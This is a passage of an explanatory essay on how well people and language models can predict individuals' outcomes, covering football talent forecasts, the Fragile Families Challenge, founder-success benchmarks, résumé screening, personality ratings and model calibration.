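Suppose a 17-year-old scores two standard deviations above the average club player on a passing test with a validity of 0.3. If he plays for an ordinary club, his estimated later performance is 0.6 standard deviations above the club average. If he instead plays for an academy whose players average one standard deviation above club players, both on the test and in later performance, his score is only one standard deviation above his own group's average. If the test predicts equally well there, the estimate is $1 + 0.3 \times 1 = 1.3$, where the 1 comes from his academy membership and the 0.3 from his score.

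There is no formula for choosing the comparison group. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that, for a new novel, books on the same topic may be a better comparison than all hardcover novels or the author's earlier books. For the midfielder, the group might be academy players his age. If two sensible groups give 5% and 15%, the coach has no good reason to insist on either figure.

### Borrowed validities and skewed outcomes

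A prediction's validity has to be measured on people like the person being judged, and often it isn't. Breen and Seltzer, in *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, point out that many studies predict who will die within a few years from samples of mixed ages. Those predictions are accurate mostly because older people die sooner, so their accuracy is little evidence that the same methods could tell which of two 30-year-olds will live longer. In Breen and Seltzer's own data on men of the same age, predictions from social and economic background were weak, and they were weaker still for Black Americans and for men with low incomes or little education.

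Forecasts of scientific careers pose a similar problem. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) notes that future h-indexes look highly predictable mainly because the index is cumulative. A scientist with an index of 40 today can't have a lower one in five years, so a forecast can be very accurate without identifying who will produce good work next. An AI system shouldn't treat that accuracy as a reason to sound confident about a doctoral student who has published nothing.

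Research on young footballers often doesn't test forecasts. Seventeen of the studies that Bergkamp and colleagues tabulate compared better and worse players at a single point in time. A test that separates good players from weaker ones today may be much worse at identifying who will be good in 2035. Even without such problems, validity is rarely known precisely. If it could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, the 24% chance of reaching the top tenth could be anywhere from 18% to 30%.

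Many outcomes that people care about are skewed, so a bell curve describes them poorly. For example, a few musicians earn a fortune and most earn little. Suppose their earnings follow a log-normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. Average earnings are then 1.65 times the median, and about 69% of musicians earn less than the average. If a teacher rates a violinist two standard deviations above the mean, and the rating has a validity of 0.3 for the logarithm of earnings, she has a 74% chance of earning more than the median. That is the same chance she would have if earnings followed a bell curve, because the skew doesn't change anyone's rank. Her chance of earning more than the average is only 54%.

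In the Höner study, 0.6% of the German under-12 players became professionals. For a boy rated two standard deviations above the average player, the formulas give a chance of about 2% if the ratings have a validity of 0.3 and 4% if it is 0.5. The bell-curve assumption matters most for rare successes like this, which lie far out in the tail, so a small departure from the curve could change those figures considerably. He would still be very unlikely to turn professional.

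### Five reports that make the same mistake

Averaging several scouts' reports helps less when the scouts share a bias, and a formula shows how much less. If $k$ reports each have validity $r$ and any two of them correlate at $c$, the validity of their average is

$$r_k = r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

Five unrelated reports with a validity of 0.3 would together reach 0.67. If they correlate at 0.8, they reach only 0.33.

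People tend to be more confident when pieces of evidence agree, even when less consistent evidence would allow a better prediction. In the 1973 experiments, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict grades from pairs of test scores and told them that every test predicted grades equally well. One pair of tests was highly correlated, and the other was unrelated. The unrelated pair allowed better predictions, but people were more confident with the correlated pair, whose scores agreed. A file in which every document praises a candidate will also make people more confident, even if every writer relied on the same manager's account.

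### Would knowing more about the person help?

In 2017, the Fragile Families Challenge tested on a large scale whether enough information about someone would push validity close to 1. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the result. The contest's organisers had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. They gave researchers 12,942 variables about each family, collected by the time the child was nine through interviews with parents, teachers and the children, and through tests and observations at home.

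Researchers predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether a parent had lost a job. They could see the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers held back the rest for scoring and measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for perfect predictions.

The best of 160 teams reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model that used four facts about the family did only slightly worse. The best score for grades, 0.19, is equivalent to a validity of 0.44. Someone with predictions that accurate could correctly pick which of two children would get better grades about 64% of the time, which is roughly how well a structured interview predicts job performance.

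The teams used many different methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and combining them barely improved accuracy. Forecasting models, like scouts, can agree because they are all missing the same information.

To find out what was missing, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had done much better or worse than predicted. They divide the error into two parts:

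$$\underbrace{E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big]}_{\text{prediction error}} = \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat f(X)-E[Y\mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $X$ is everything the model knows about the child, and $\hat f(X)$ is the model's prediction. Irreducible error arises because children with identical data have different outcomes, and learning error arises because the model gets the average outcome for those children wrong.

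A boy in the study called Charles shows how irreducible error happens. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he got 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered. Data collected when he was nine could not have included the move. In other cases the information existed but was too coarse. The model predicted an average of 2.71 for Hennessey, who got 1.25. She had told interviewers that she felt "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest answer available, but her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police.

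Collecting more data can therefore mean adding families or adding facts about each family. Adding families reduces learning error but can't reveal what happened in Charles's basement. Adding facts about each family reduces irreducible error, but it can increase learning error because the model has more numbers to estimate. A simple model that uses 1,000 facts and every possible pair of them has 500,500 numbers to estimate.

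In a 2024 contest that tested both survey data and government records, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*). Some of them could train their models on the records of about four million people. The best model based on those records correctly identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. Training on more than about 100,000 people hardly improved the predictions.

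Models trained on a survey with known outcomes for only 987 people did at least as well. The best one found 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of the people it picked did have one, partly because births were more common in the survey sample. Its main advantage was that the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. One well-chosen question can improve a prediction more than millions of extra records. A coach might learn more by asking a boy whether he wants to be a footballer than by collecting another season of passing data.

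Even with perfect information about a person, chance limits how well a model can predict that person's life. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which a model knows everyone's age, relationship and intentions, so the only uncertainty left is luck in conception, pregnancy and contraception. The model correctly identified between 83% and 99% of the people who had a child, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. Real models do much worse, so better information could still help. But luck also affects other parts of life, and *Luck and Predictability in the Life Course* (Sage, van de Rijt and colleagues, 2026) identifies unexpected life events as a likely reason why lives are so hard to predict.

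The newest results on the Fragile Families data cover far more outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes for the families when the children were 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median $R^2$ was 0.03. Picking the best of many models can inflate its score, so they tested each chosen model on families that hadn't been used to choose it. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did worse than a model that used a single fact.

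Some outcomes were much easier to predict. The score was 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income, which change slowly or follow a known course. The child's sex and height at age nine predicted later height as well as the full procedure did. Lundberg and colleagues likewise expect better predictions when an earlier measurement of the same thing is a good guide, or when the forecast covers a very short period. A forecast of how well a boy will pass the ball next week can therefore deserve far more confidence than a forecast of his career.

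Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and say that newer ones might do better on these data. In the Dutch contest, a language model trained on people's life histories did slightly worse than an older method based on decision trees. Progress is still possible, but anyone claiming that a model can predict a child's life from a page of notes would need to show that it has a far better record than any of these.

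### "My son is not a statistic"

A father told that his son has a 3.5% chance of reaching the top 1% may reasonably object that the figure describes other boys. Breen and Seltzer found that among American men born in 1910 who reached 65, college graduates lived nearly three years longer than men with only elementary schooling. Yet their best model, which used the men's circumstances at about 30, explained only 1.3% of the variation in age at death. Most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82, but every group included some men who died in their late sixties and others who lived past 95.

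A real difference between groups can therefore provide only a little information about one man. On the bell-curve assumption, we could use Breen and Seltzer's model to predict correctly, about 54% of the time, which of two men would live longer. Someone who says 54% has already allowed for everything that makes each man different. It would be a mistake to say 90%, or to declare that the graduate will outlive the other man.

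The father can't avoid groups either. If he says that his son trains harder than anyone else, that matters only because boys who train harder tend to do better. It may be a good reason to compare the boy with a different group and give him a higher number. (Whether it is fair to turn a boy away because of how others turned out is a moral question, and the number doesn't settle it.)

Personal details can also lead people to ignore useful statistics, even when the details are irrelevant. Kahneman and Tversky told some people that a set of 100 descriptions covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others the reverse. When people knew nothing else about a man, they sensibly put the chance that he was an engineer at 30% or 70%, depending on which mix they had been given. Then they read that Dick was 30, married, highly able and liked by his colleagues, none of which helps show whether he is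 an engineer. Both groups put the chance at 50%. A father's page of stories about his son could similarly distort a forecast that started at 3.5%.

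## How accurately do language models judge ability and personality?

A coach who asks a language model about his midfielder needs to know how often such models are right about players. Researchers have measured how often models are right about company founders, because anyone can look up which companies succeeded. For job applicants, they have mostly checked whether models notice the qualifications on a résumé, and for personality, they have compared models' ratings with how people describe themselves. Most of the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

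### Picking successful founders

Very few of the young companies that venture capital firms invest in become big successes. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can predict from founders' careers who will build such a company. It used profiles of 9,000 founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018. A founder counts as successful if the company raised more than $500 million, or if it was sold or went public at a value above that. By this standard, 810 founders (9%) succeeded.

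Each profile lists the founder's education and earlier jobs, the new company's industry, and any companies the founder had previously sold or taken public. A model that recognised the founder could answer from the known outcome instead of judging the profile. In an early trial, OpenAI's o3 searched the web and identified a biotechnology founder in under two minutes from two past jobs and the rough sale prices of the companies. Chen and colleagues therefore removed names, employers, places and dates, and replaced each university with its world ranking. They tested the changes by asking models to name 300 of the successful founders from the original and altered profiles. A model with web search named 77% from the original profiles and 15% from the altered ones. A model without web search named 17% and 1%.

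When Chen and colleagues hid only the founders' names, 46% of the founders GPT-4o picked had succeeded, compared with 29% when the researchers also removed the other details. They suspect that most of the difference came from GPT-4o recognizing the founders, although the fuller profiles also contained more useful information.

They scored the models on precision, the share of a model's picks who succeeded, and recall, the share of successful founders it picked. The $F_{0.5}$ score combines the two and gives precision twice the weight, because investors lose more from a bad investment than from a missed one:

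$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{0.25 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The last column below follows roughly from the other figures.

| Model | Precision | Recall | $F_{0.5}$ | Founders picked, of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 25.1% | 450 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.6% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 180 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.5% | 10.1% | 21.2% | 280 |
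| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 20.9% | 130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 20.1% | 2,800 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.9% | 48.6% | 19.4% | 2,300 |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 16.2% | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 15.1% | 4,400 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 11.8% | 40 |

All nine models did better than chance, since even Gemini 2.5 Flash's picks succeeded more often than the 9% base rate. But the score is a poor guide to which model judges founders best. Although DeepSeek-V3's picks were the most accurate, it made so few that it scored barely above the 11.0% it would have got by picking everybody. GPT-5 might have beaten GPT-4o if Chen and colleagues had asked each model for its best 450 founders.

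### Did the models beat the investors?

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o outperforms leading venture capital firms. GPT-4o's picks succeeded at 3.2 times the benchmark's base rate, while companies backed by top firms succeed at 2.9 times the base rate outside the benchmark. On this definition, about 1.9% of comparable American startups outside the benchmark succeed, compared with 3.2% of companies backed by the startup programme Y Combinator and 5.6% of those backed by top firms.

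Chen and colleagues warn that such multiples may not carry over to a population where success is rarer. In this case the correction helps the model. GPT-4o picked 16.2% of the successful founders and about 3.9% of the others. If it did the same where only 1.9% succeed, about 7% of its picks would succeed, still more than the top firms' 5.6%. (It would also mean that a flat "this founder will succeed" was wrong 93% of the time.)

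The comparison has bigger problems. Investors can't choose from all founders, because they compete for the best ones and see only some of the rest. We also don't know what share of the successful founders the top firms backed, which matters because a judge can raise precision by picking only the most obvious cases. GPT-4o was also trained on text written years after most of these companies started. Because the profiles state the industry, its predictions may draw on which industries produced the decade's most successful companies, even when it can't recognise a founder.

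On the other hand, investors knew about the product and had met the founder, while the models saw only a career summary. Investors' money and contacts may also have helped their companies succeed. So the models' results are impressive given so little evidence, but they don't show that a fund run by GPT-4o would have beaten one run by people.

A fairer contest would give people and models the same material before anyone knows the outcome. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes such a tournament, in which people and models used anonymised summaries to rank 30 Kickstarter projects by how much money each would raise. But the summaries describe products, so even a clear win for the models would be little evidence of how well they judge founders.

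A simple rule might do as well as the models. *When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) tested a rule that predicted success for every founder who had previously sold a company or taken one public. On 900 founders, the rule scored 28.9%, higher than any of the nine models. That score was probably lucky, because among the other 3,600 founders in the public half of the data, 106 had such a record and 24.5% of them succeeded, which works out to a score of only about 17%.

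Ihlamur's full statistical model used 28 facts about each career and scored 28.1% on the 4,500 founders whose outcomes the organisers had kept private. It correctly identified 73 of the 405 who succeeded. It had learned from thousands of examples, whereas the nine language models had to rely on general knowledge.

Ihlamur argues that the limit comes from the data, because most successful founders have careers that look just like those of founders who fail. That can't be the whole explanation, since he also reports that a language model trained for this task reached 36.6%. Language models still dominated the public leaderboard in May 2026, according to *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026).

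### Can models find the better résumé?

Employers can't easily check whether they rejected the right applicants, so researchers have tested models on pairs of résumés where they know which one is better. For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with real job advertisements and had language models write a résumé that met every requirement. They then made a weaker version by removing one, two or three required qualifications, or a stronger one by adding qualifications the employer would prefer. The nine models they tested could choose either résumé or decline to choose.

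The table shows how often five of the models chose the better résumé. The ranges show how this rate varied depending on which of two language models had written the résumés.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
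| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

For most of the models, including the last two, more than nine in ten failures were refusals to choose. The last two therefore weren't guessing at random when the résumés were very similar, although their results look that way. Declining may be sensible when the only difference is a word like "passion". The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the exception, and chose the weaker candidate in about two thirds of its failures.

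Models did an average of 9 percentage points worse on real résumés that people had posted on Reddit. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 97% to 92% for software jobs.

Castleman and colleagues also tested pairs of résumés with equal qualifications that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or sex. A good judge should decline to choose between them. For software jobs, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the time and Gemma 3 12B only 37%. Some models described the candidates as equally qualified but still chose one for "better formatting", although the résumés looked alike.

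### The same candidate gets different verdicts

Even with newer models, the verdict can depend heavily on how an employer asks the question. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models that anyone can download (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B). They used 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and made stronger and weaker versions of them, much as Castleman and colleagues had.

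All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it 58% more often in that position, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. When it came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. An employer who uses them to compare candidates should at least run each comparison in both orders.

Scoring one résumé at a time avoids this problem, and scores out of 100 reflected changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no decisions did. In one case, MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineer's résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when it gained three preferred ones. When Roy and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no decision instead, the model shortlisted all three versions every time.

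The same score also means different things from different models. For each model, Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best separated the résumés it would shortlist from those it would reject. The cutoff was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for the other two. So a candidate with a 65 would usually be shortlisted by the first two models and rejected by the others. Roy and colleagues call this poor calibration, but a suitability score isn't a probability, and checking it as one would require finding out how often people with that score do well.

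The models also overlooked missing qualifications. Roy and colleagues gave them a list of qualifications and asked whether the résumé showed each one. All four reliably detected qualifications that the researchers had added. When three required ones had been removed, detection of their absence ranged from 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 26% for MiniMax-M3. A model that misses such an absence could easily tell an employer that a candidate meets every requirement when she doesn't.

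Wording can change a language model's verdict on a job candidate even when the facts stay the same. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's résumé in five ways, checking that the qualifications stayed the same. The versions included one with padding, one with paragraphs instead of bullet points, one with the polished prose of an AI rewrite, and one with the kind of layout errors that appear when software extracts text from a file.

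Six small models scored every résumé separately. The best, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78% of pairs, and the others did so in 55% to 64%. When only the presentation changed, 28.5% to 45.6% of the comparisons had a different result.

Those figures probably make the problem look worse than it is. A fifth of the pairs consisted of equally good candidates, and a change from a tie to a slight preference counted as a different result. The models were also much smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots. Still, a candidate who asks a chatbot why her résumé scored 60 may get an explanation about her abilities even if a badly converted PDF caused the score.

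### From a résumé to a job

These three studies measured whether models recognise qualifications. None followed anyone who was hired, so they don't show whether models can predict who will do the job well, which is what an employer wants to know. Even the order of qualifications is open to some dispute. Roy and colleagues asked 15 experts to review the job criteria and the intended ranking of the résumés, and their average agreement was 81%.

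Suppose, for illustration, that the qualifications on a résumé correlate with job performance at 0.2. An employer who always chose the better-qualified of two random candidates would get the better worker about 56% of the time. If a model made the choice and picked the less-qualified candidate in one comparison out of ten, the rate would fall only to 55%. The model could read résumés almost perfectly and still predict job performance poorly, because most of the uncertainty is in how qualifications relate to performance.

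We therefore can't compare the validity of a language model's résumé scores with the validity of 0.42 for structured interviews. To measure it, someone would have to record models' scores for a few hundred applicants, hire people without looking at the scores, and compare the scores with the employees' performance a year or two later.

### Personality from what people write and say

Most studies of personality use the "Big Five" traits, which are openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and unstable moods). Researchers ask a model to rate someone's traits from text, then compare its ratings with the person's own questionnaire answers.

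Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested three language models on interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. GPT-4.1 Mini's ratings of conscientiousness correlated with people's self-ratings at 0.25. No other trait's correlation exceeded 0.15 for any of the models. Llama 3.3 70B's correlations for extraversion and neuroticism were as low as −0.10, meaning it had a slight tendency to give lower ratings to people who rated themselves higher.

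At a correlation of 0.25, if the model rates one of two random people as more conscientious, that person will also have the higher self-rating about 58% of the time. GPT-4.1 Mini did best on the questionnaire item "tends to be lazy", with a correlation of 0.27. All three models had negative correlations for "is outgoing, sociable", even though human strangers judge extraversion better than most traits. Many participants were dealing with illness or trouble at work, so they may not have been at their most sociable in the interviews.

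Other kinds of text have given better results. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports the figures for Facebook posts, and *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) reports those for essays and chats. Both papers summarise earlier studies.

| What the model read | Model | Correlation with self-ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews about recent experiences | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.25 for conscientiousness, at most 0.15 for other traits |
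| Facebook posts | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.29–0.33 |
| Essays and other writing | GPT-4 | 0.25–0.29 at best |
| Chats in which the model tried to assess the user | GPT-4 | 0.44–0.45 on average |

The chats probably gave the best results because the model's questions could draw out the information needed for its ratings. When GPT-4 instead acted as an ordinary assistant, which is closer to how most people use chatbots, its ratings were the least accurate in that study.

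Giving the model more text improved its accuracy only up to a point. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the first 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of an interview, then the first 1,000, and then the whole transcript. Most correlations were below 0.06 with 100 tokens. They peaked at about 0.2 with 1,000, and the full transcript didn't improve them further. The judges in Oskamp's experiment also gained little accuracy from reading more of a man's life story.

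The model was far more consistent than accurate. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the ratings three times, the reliability for the five traits ranged from 0.81 to 1.00. A reliability of 0.81 would allow a validity of up to 0.90, so random variation in the answers can't explain correlations of 0.25. A user who repeats a question and gets the same answer therefore learns almost nothing new about the person.

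Di Cursi and colleagues had GPT-4 and four small models judge from essays, Facebook posts or Reddit posts whether the writer had each trait. Of 135 combinations of model, trait, text and instructions, only 13 scored at least 0.5 on a standard accuracy measure both for people with the trait and for people without it. Coin tosses would score about 0.5 if half the people had the trait. Openness and agreeableness were the easiest traits to detect, and extraversion and neuroticism the hardest. Detailed descriptions of a trait made the models more likely to attribute it to everyone.

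The most favourable evidence comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), a study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Models rated people's personalities from recordings of their spontaneous thoughts and from daily video diaries. These ratings matched people's self-ratings about as well as ratings by people who know them usually do, or better. The models' ratings also predicted people's emotions, stress and social behaviour, and whether they had received a mental health diagnosis, according to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*.

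Those predictions matter because they don't rest only on how people describe themselves. But a diary is unusually revealing, and stress is easy to predict when someone talks about being stressed every evening. The friends and relatives in the usual comparisons hadn't judged from the same diaries, so the result doesn't show that a model can judge someone from a diary better than a person would.

Di Cursi and colleagues describe one study in which people and a model judged the same individuals by the same standard. In that study, Derner and colleagues (2024) had 155 Czech participants write four short letters, including a job application and an apology. GPT-4 sorted the writers into low, medium and high on each trait. Two human raters consistently did better, and so did the writers' partners, who knew much more about them. GPT-4 often rated writers "high" and rarely "low". Nobody seems to have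 repeated this comparison with the newest models.

Training could make language models' judgments more accurate. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compared several ways of scoring people's written answers, and found that ready-made language models matched self-ratings worst, while more customised ones did better. But a café owner who pastes a few emails into a chatbot to find out whether her prospective partner is honest is using a ready-made model. Honesty also isn't one of the Big Five personality traits, so even an excellent result on these tests wouldn't show how far she should trust the answer.

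### What a model knows about how people live

Instead of rating someone's character, a model can try to predict what the person does. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measured how much GPT-4 knows about this by asking how many real cases a conventional statistical method would need in order to predict equally well. They call this number the equivalent sample size:

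$$N^* = \min\{N : e_N \le e_{\text{model}}\}$$

Here $e_{\text{model}}$ is the language model's average error, and $e_N$ is the statistical method's average error after learning from $N$ people. If GPT-4 predicts as well on a question as the statistical method trained on 600 people, its general knowledge is worth 600 observations for that question.

Gao and colleagues used a large American household survey from 2021, released after GPT-4's training data ended. They gave the model details about each person, such as age, job, education, family and health, and asked it to predict the person's hourly wage and whether they owned their home, drank or smoked. The last column gives the lowest value that the data allow at 95% confidence, for two statistical methods.

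| Outcome | GPT-4's error | Equivalent sample size, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | wrong for 24% | 590–676 people |
| Drinking | wrong for 40% | 41–59 people |
| Hourly wage | typically off by about $12.50 | 17–20 people |
| Smoking | wrong for 23% | 1 person |

GPT-4 was right about smoking slightly more often than about home ownership, but its answers about smoking seem to be almost uninformative. This is probably because most Americans don't smoke, so someone could do about as well by answering "no" for everybody. A score of 77% correct is less impressive when compared with the base rate, as with forecasts of which children will turn professional.

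These results are about people's current lives, and predicting their futures would probably be harder. GPT-4 is also an old model. But its accuracy varied enough across outcomes to suggest that how well a model answers one question about people is a poor guide to how well it answers another. The coach can't infer from a model's accuracy at guessing who owns a house that it will also judge 17-year-old midfielders accurately.

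### Hardly anyone has tested models on athletes

Very few studies have tested how well language models forecast athletes' careers. *A Survey of Large Models in Sports* (August 2026) covers talent scouting only briefly. It describes work that uses models to analyse player data and turn scouts' written reports into searchable records. This could save a club a lot of time, but it doesn't show whether a model can predict which players will succeed.

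The closest test, *Trouble with the Curve* (Danovitch, 2019), predates today's chatbots. It collected almost 10,000 published scouting reports on young baseball players and trained five small neural networks to predict who would reach the major leagues by age 24. Just over 7,000 reports were usable, and nearly 80% of them described players who hadn't made it.

The networks were right between 65% and 74% of the time, less often than someone would be by predicting failure for every player. Danovitch had deliberately given the rare successes more weight in most of the networks, which lowers this figure. He considers the results moderate evidence that scouts' descriptions help predict who will succeed. The age limit was also harsh, since a player who reached the major leagues at 25 counted as a failure.

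Danovitch had to hide the players' names, because a network could otherwise learn that any report mentioning "Alford" was about a player who succeeded. Hiding names might not be enough with a modern language model. Its training data may cover these players' whole careers, so it could identify one from his signing bonus and the year he struggled in a junior league. The coach's midfielder has no career in that data, so a high score on famous players' old reports would be little evidence of how well the model can judge him.

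## Is a language model's confidence about people a guide to its accuracy?

A model that is often wrong about people can still be useful if it sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. A coach could then act on its confident judgments and ignore the rest. Whether that works depends on the kind of question, and most of the evidence comes from questions that don't involve judging people.

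### Hard questions and easy ones

In the preregistered study by Michael and colleagues, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by nine percentage points on average, but they erred in both directions. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 59% right. Nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well. Psychologists find the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. A simple explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so when questions get harder, confidence falls much less than accuracy does.

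To vary the difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers built LifeEval, the test in which models guess a person's age at death to within a given number of years. American life tables give the chance of dying at each age, so the researchers could calculate the right probability for any guess. For a guess of age $k$ and a margin of $r$ years, it is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

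where $S_i$ is the chance that the person lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone of that age dies before the next birthday. The score therefore doesn't depend on luck, as it would with a single real death.

| Models | Average confidence | Average chance of being right | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.94 |
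| Six other models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.48 |

The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, so both groups guessed ages almost equally well. They differed mainly in how well they judged their own guesses. Claude Haiku 3, for example, averaged 80% confidence when its chance of being right was 53%.

The reasoning models' results are encouraging, but LifeEval gives only a person's sex and age, so the right answer is a base rate. The models may have seen the published tables in training. Nobody has published such a table for the careers of 17-year-old midfielders. Forecasting a career is also hard, and models tend to be most overconfident on hard questions.

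*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, including spatial puzzles, exact calculations and words from particular places in famous books. A quarter of the questions asked for facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each question had four options, so someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875.

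Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, with 82.7% of its answers right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated, but the two models' calibration scores are equal to three decimals, so the human tester is a clearer example of the difference between accuracy and good confidence. The tester got 70.5% of answers right. Someone with that accuracy who stated the same confidence every time could have scored no better than 0.208, where lower is better. The tester beat that score, and so must have had a good idea of which answers were right. The same calculation for Gemini gives 0.143, so varying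 its confidence improved its score much less.

On the unknowable questions, models typically stated 25% confidence, which was if anything too low, so their confidence evidently reflected their lack of information about the kiosk. A question about a stranger's honesty usually comes with a few emails or an anecdote. These are nearly worthless as evidence, but that may be harder for a model to detect than having no information at all.

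### Predictions about individuals

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., September 2025) tested four models on 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets. Many of the tasks were about people, such as predicting whether someone had diabetes or would accept a bank's offer, while others were about things like flight delays. The models received a list of facts about each case but no examples to learn from.

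In the median dataset, GPT-4o-mini gave a higher probability to a random case with the outcome than to a random case without it about 72% of the time. But its probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 24 percentage points. In many datasets, nearly all the probabilities were too high, or nearly all were too low. Such a model might rank 100 academy players sensibly but give each a 40% to 80% chance of signing a contract when only ten will. This is mostly a mistake about the base rate, unlike the usual kind of overconfidence, where probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%.

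Even so, predictions with probabilities closer to 0% or 100% were more often right in many tasks. Given one right and one wrong prediction, the right one had the more extreme probability nearly 90% of the time in the best tasks, but only about 40% in the worst. Extreme probabilities were most informative in tasks where the model already predicted well, so they are less useful for spotting errors in tasks where it predicts poorly.

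A user can't identify those tasks by topic. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in performance was between datasets, and the rest was between outcomes in the same dataset. Asking the smaller models how well they would do didn't help either, though GPT-4o's answers were somewhat informative. Ren and colleagues found that how widely a model's probabilities varied from case to case was a better sign of its performance. A club whose model gives nearly every player the same chance has reason to suspect that the model can't distinguish between them.

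A model can have the same weakness even when its average error is low. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could answer personality questionnaires as particular people would. Many models' predictions stayed near the population average, so their errors were small, but they gave little information about the individual. GPT-4 did better, though only for some traits.

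In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) asked GPT-4.1 for the probability that a student would get the next step of a chemistry problem right. They had recordings of ten students thinking aloud over 630 steps. They gave the model either the student's latest remark alone, or that remark together with the problem, the student's earlier entries and a tutoring program's feedback.

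| What GPT-4.1 saw | Average predicted chance of success | Actual success rate | How often a success got a higher probability than a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest remark | 69% | 36% | 53% |
| The remark and its context | 83% | 36% | 57% |

GPT-4.1 overestimated the students' chances of success by 33 percentage points with little context and by 47 with more. The extra context raised its estimates a lot but barely helped it tell successes from failures. Predicting a 36% chance of success for every step would have given a Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better), compared with 0.45 for predicting 83%.

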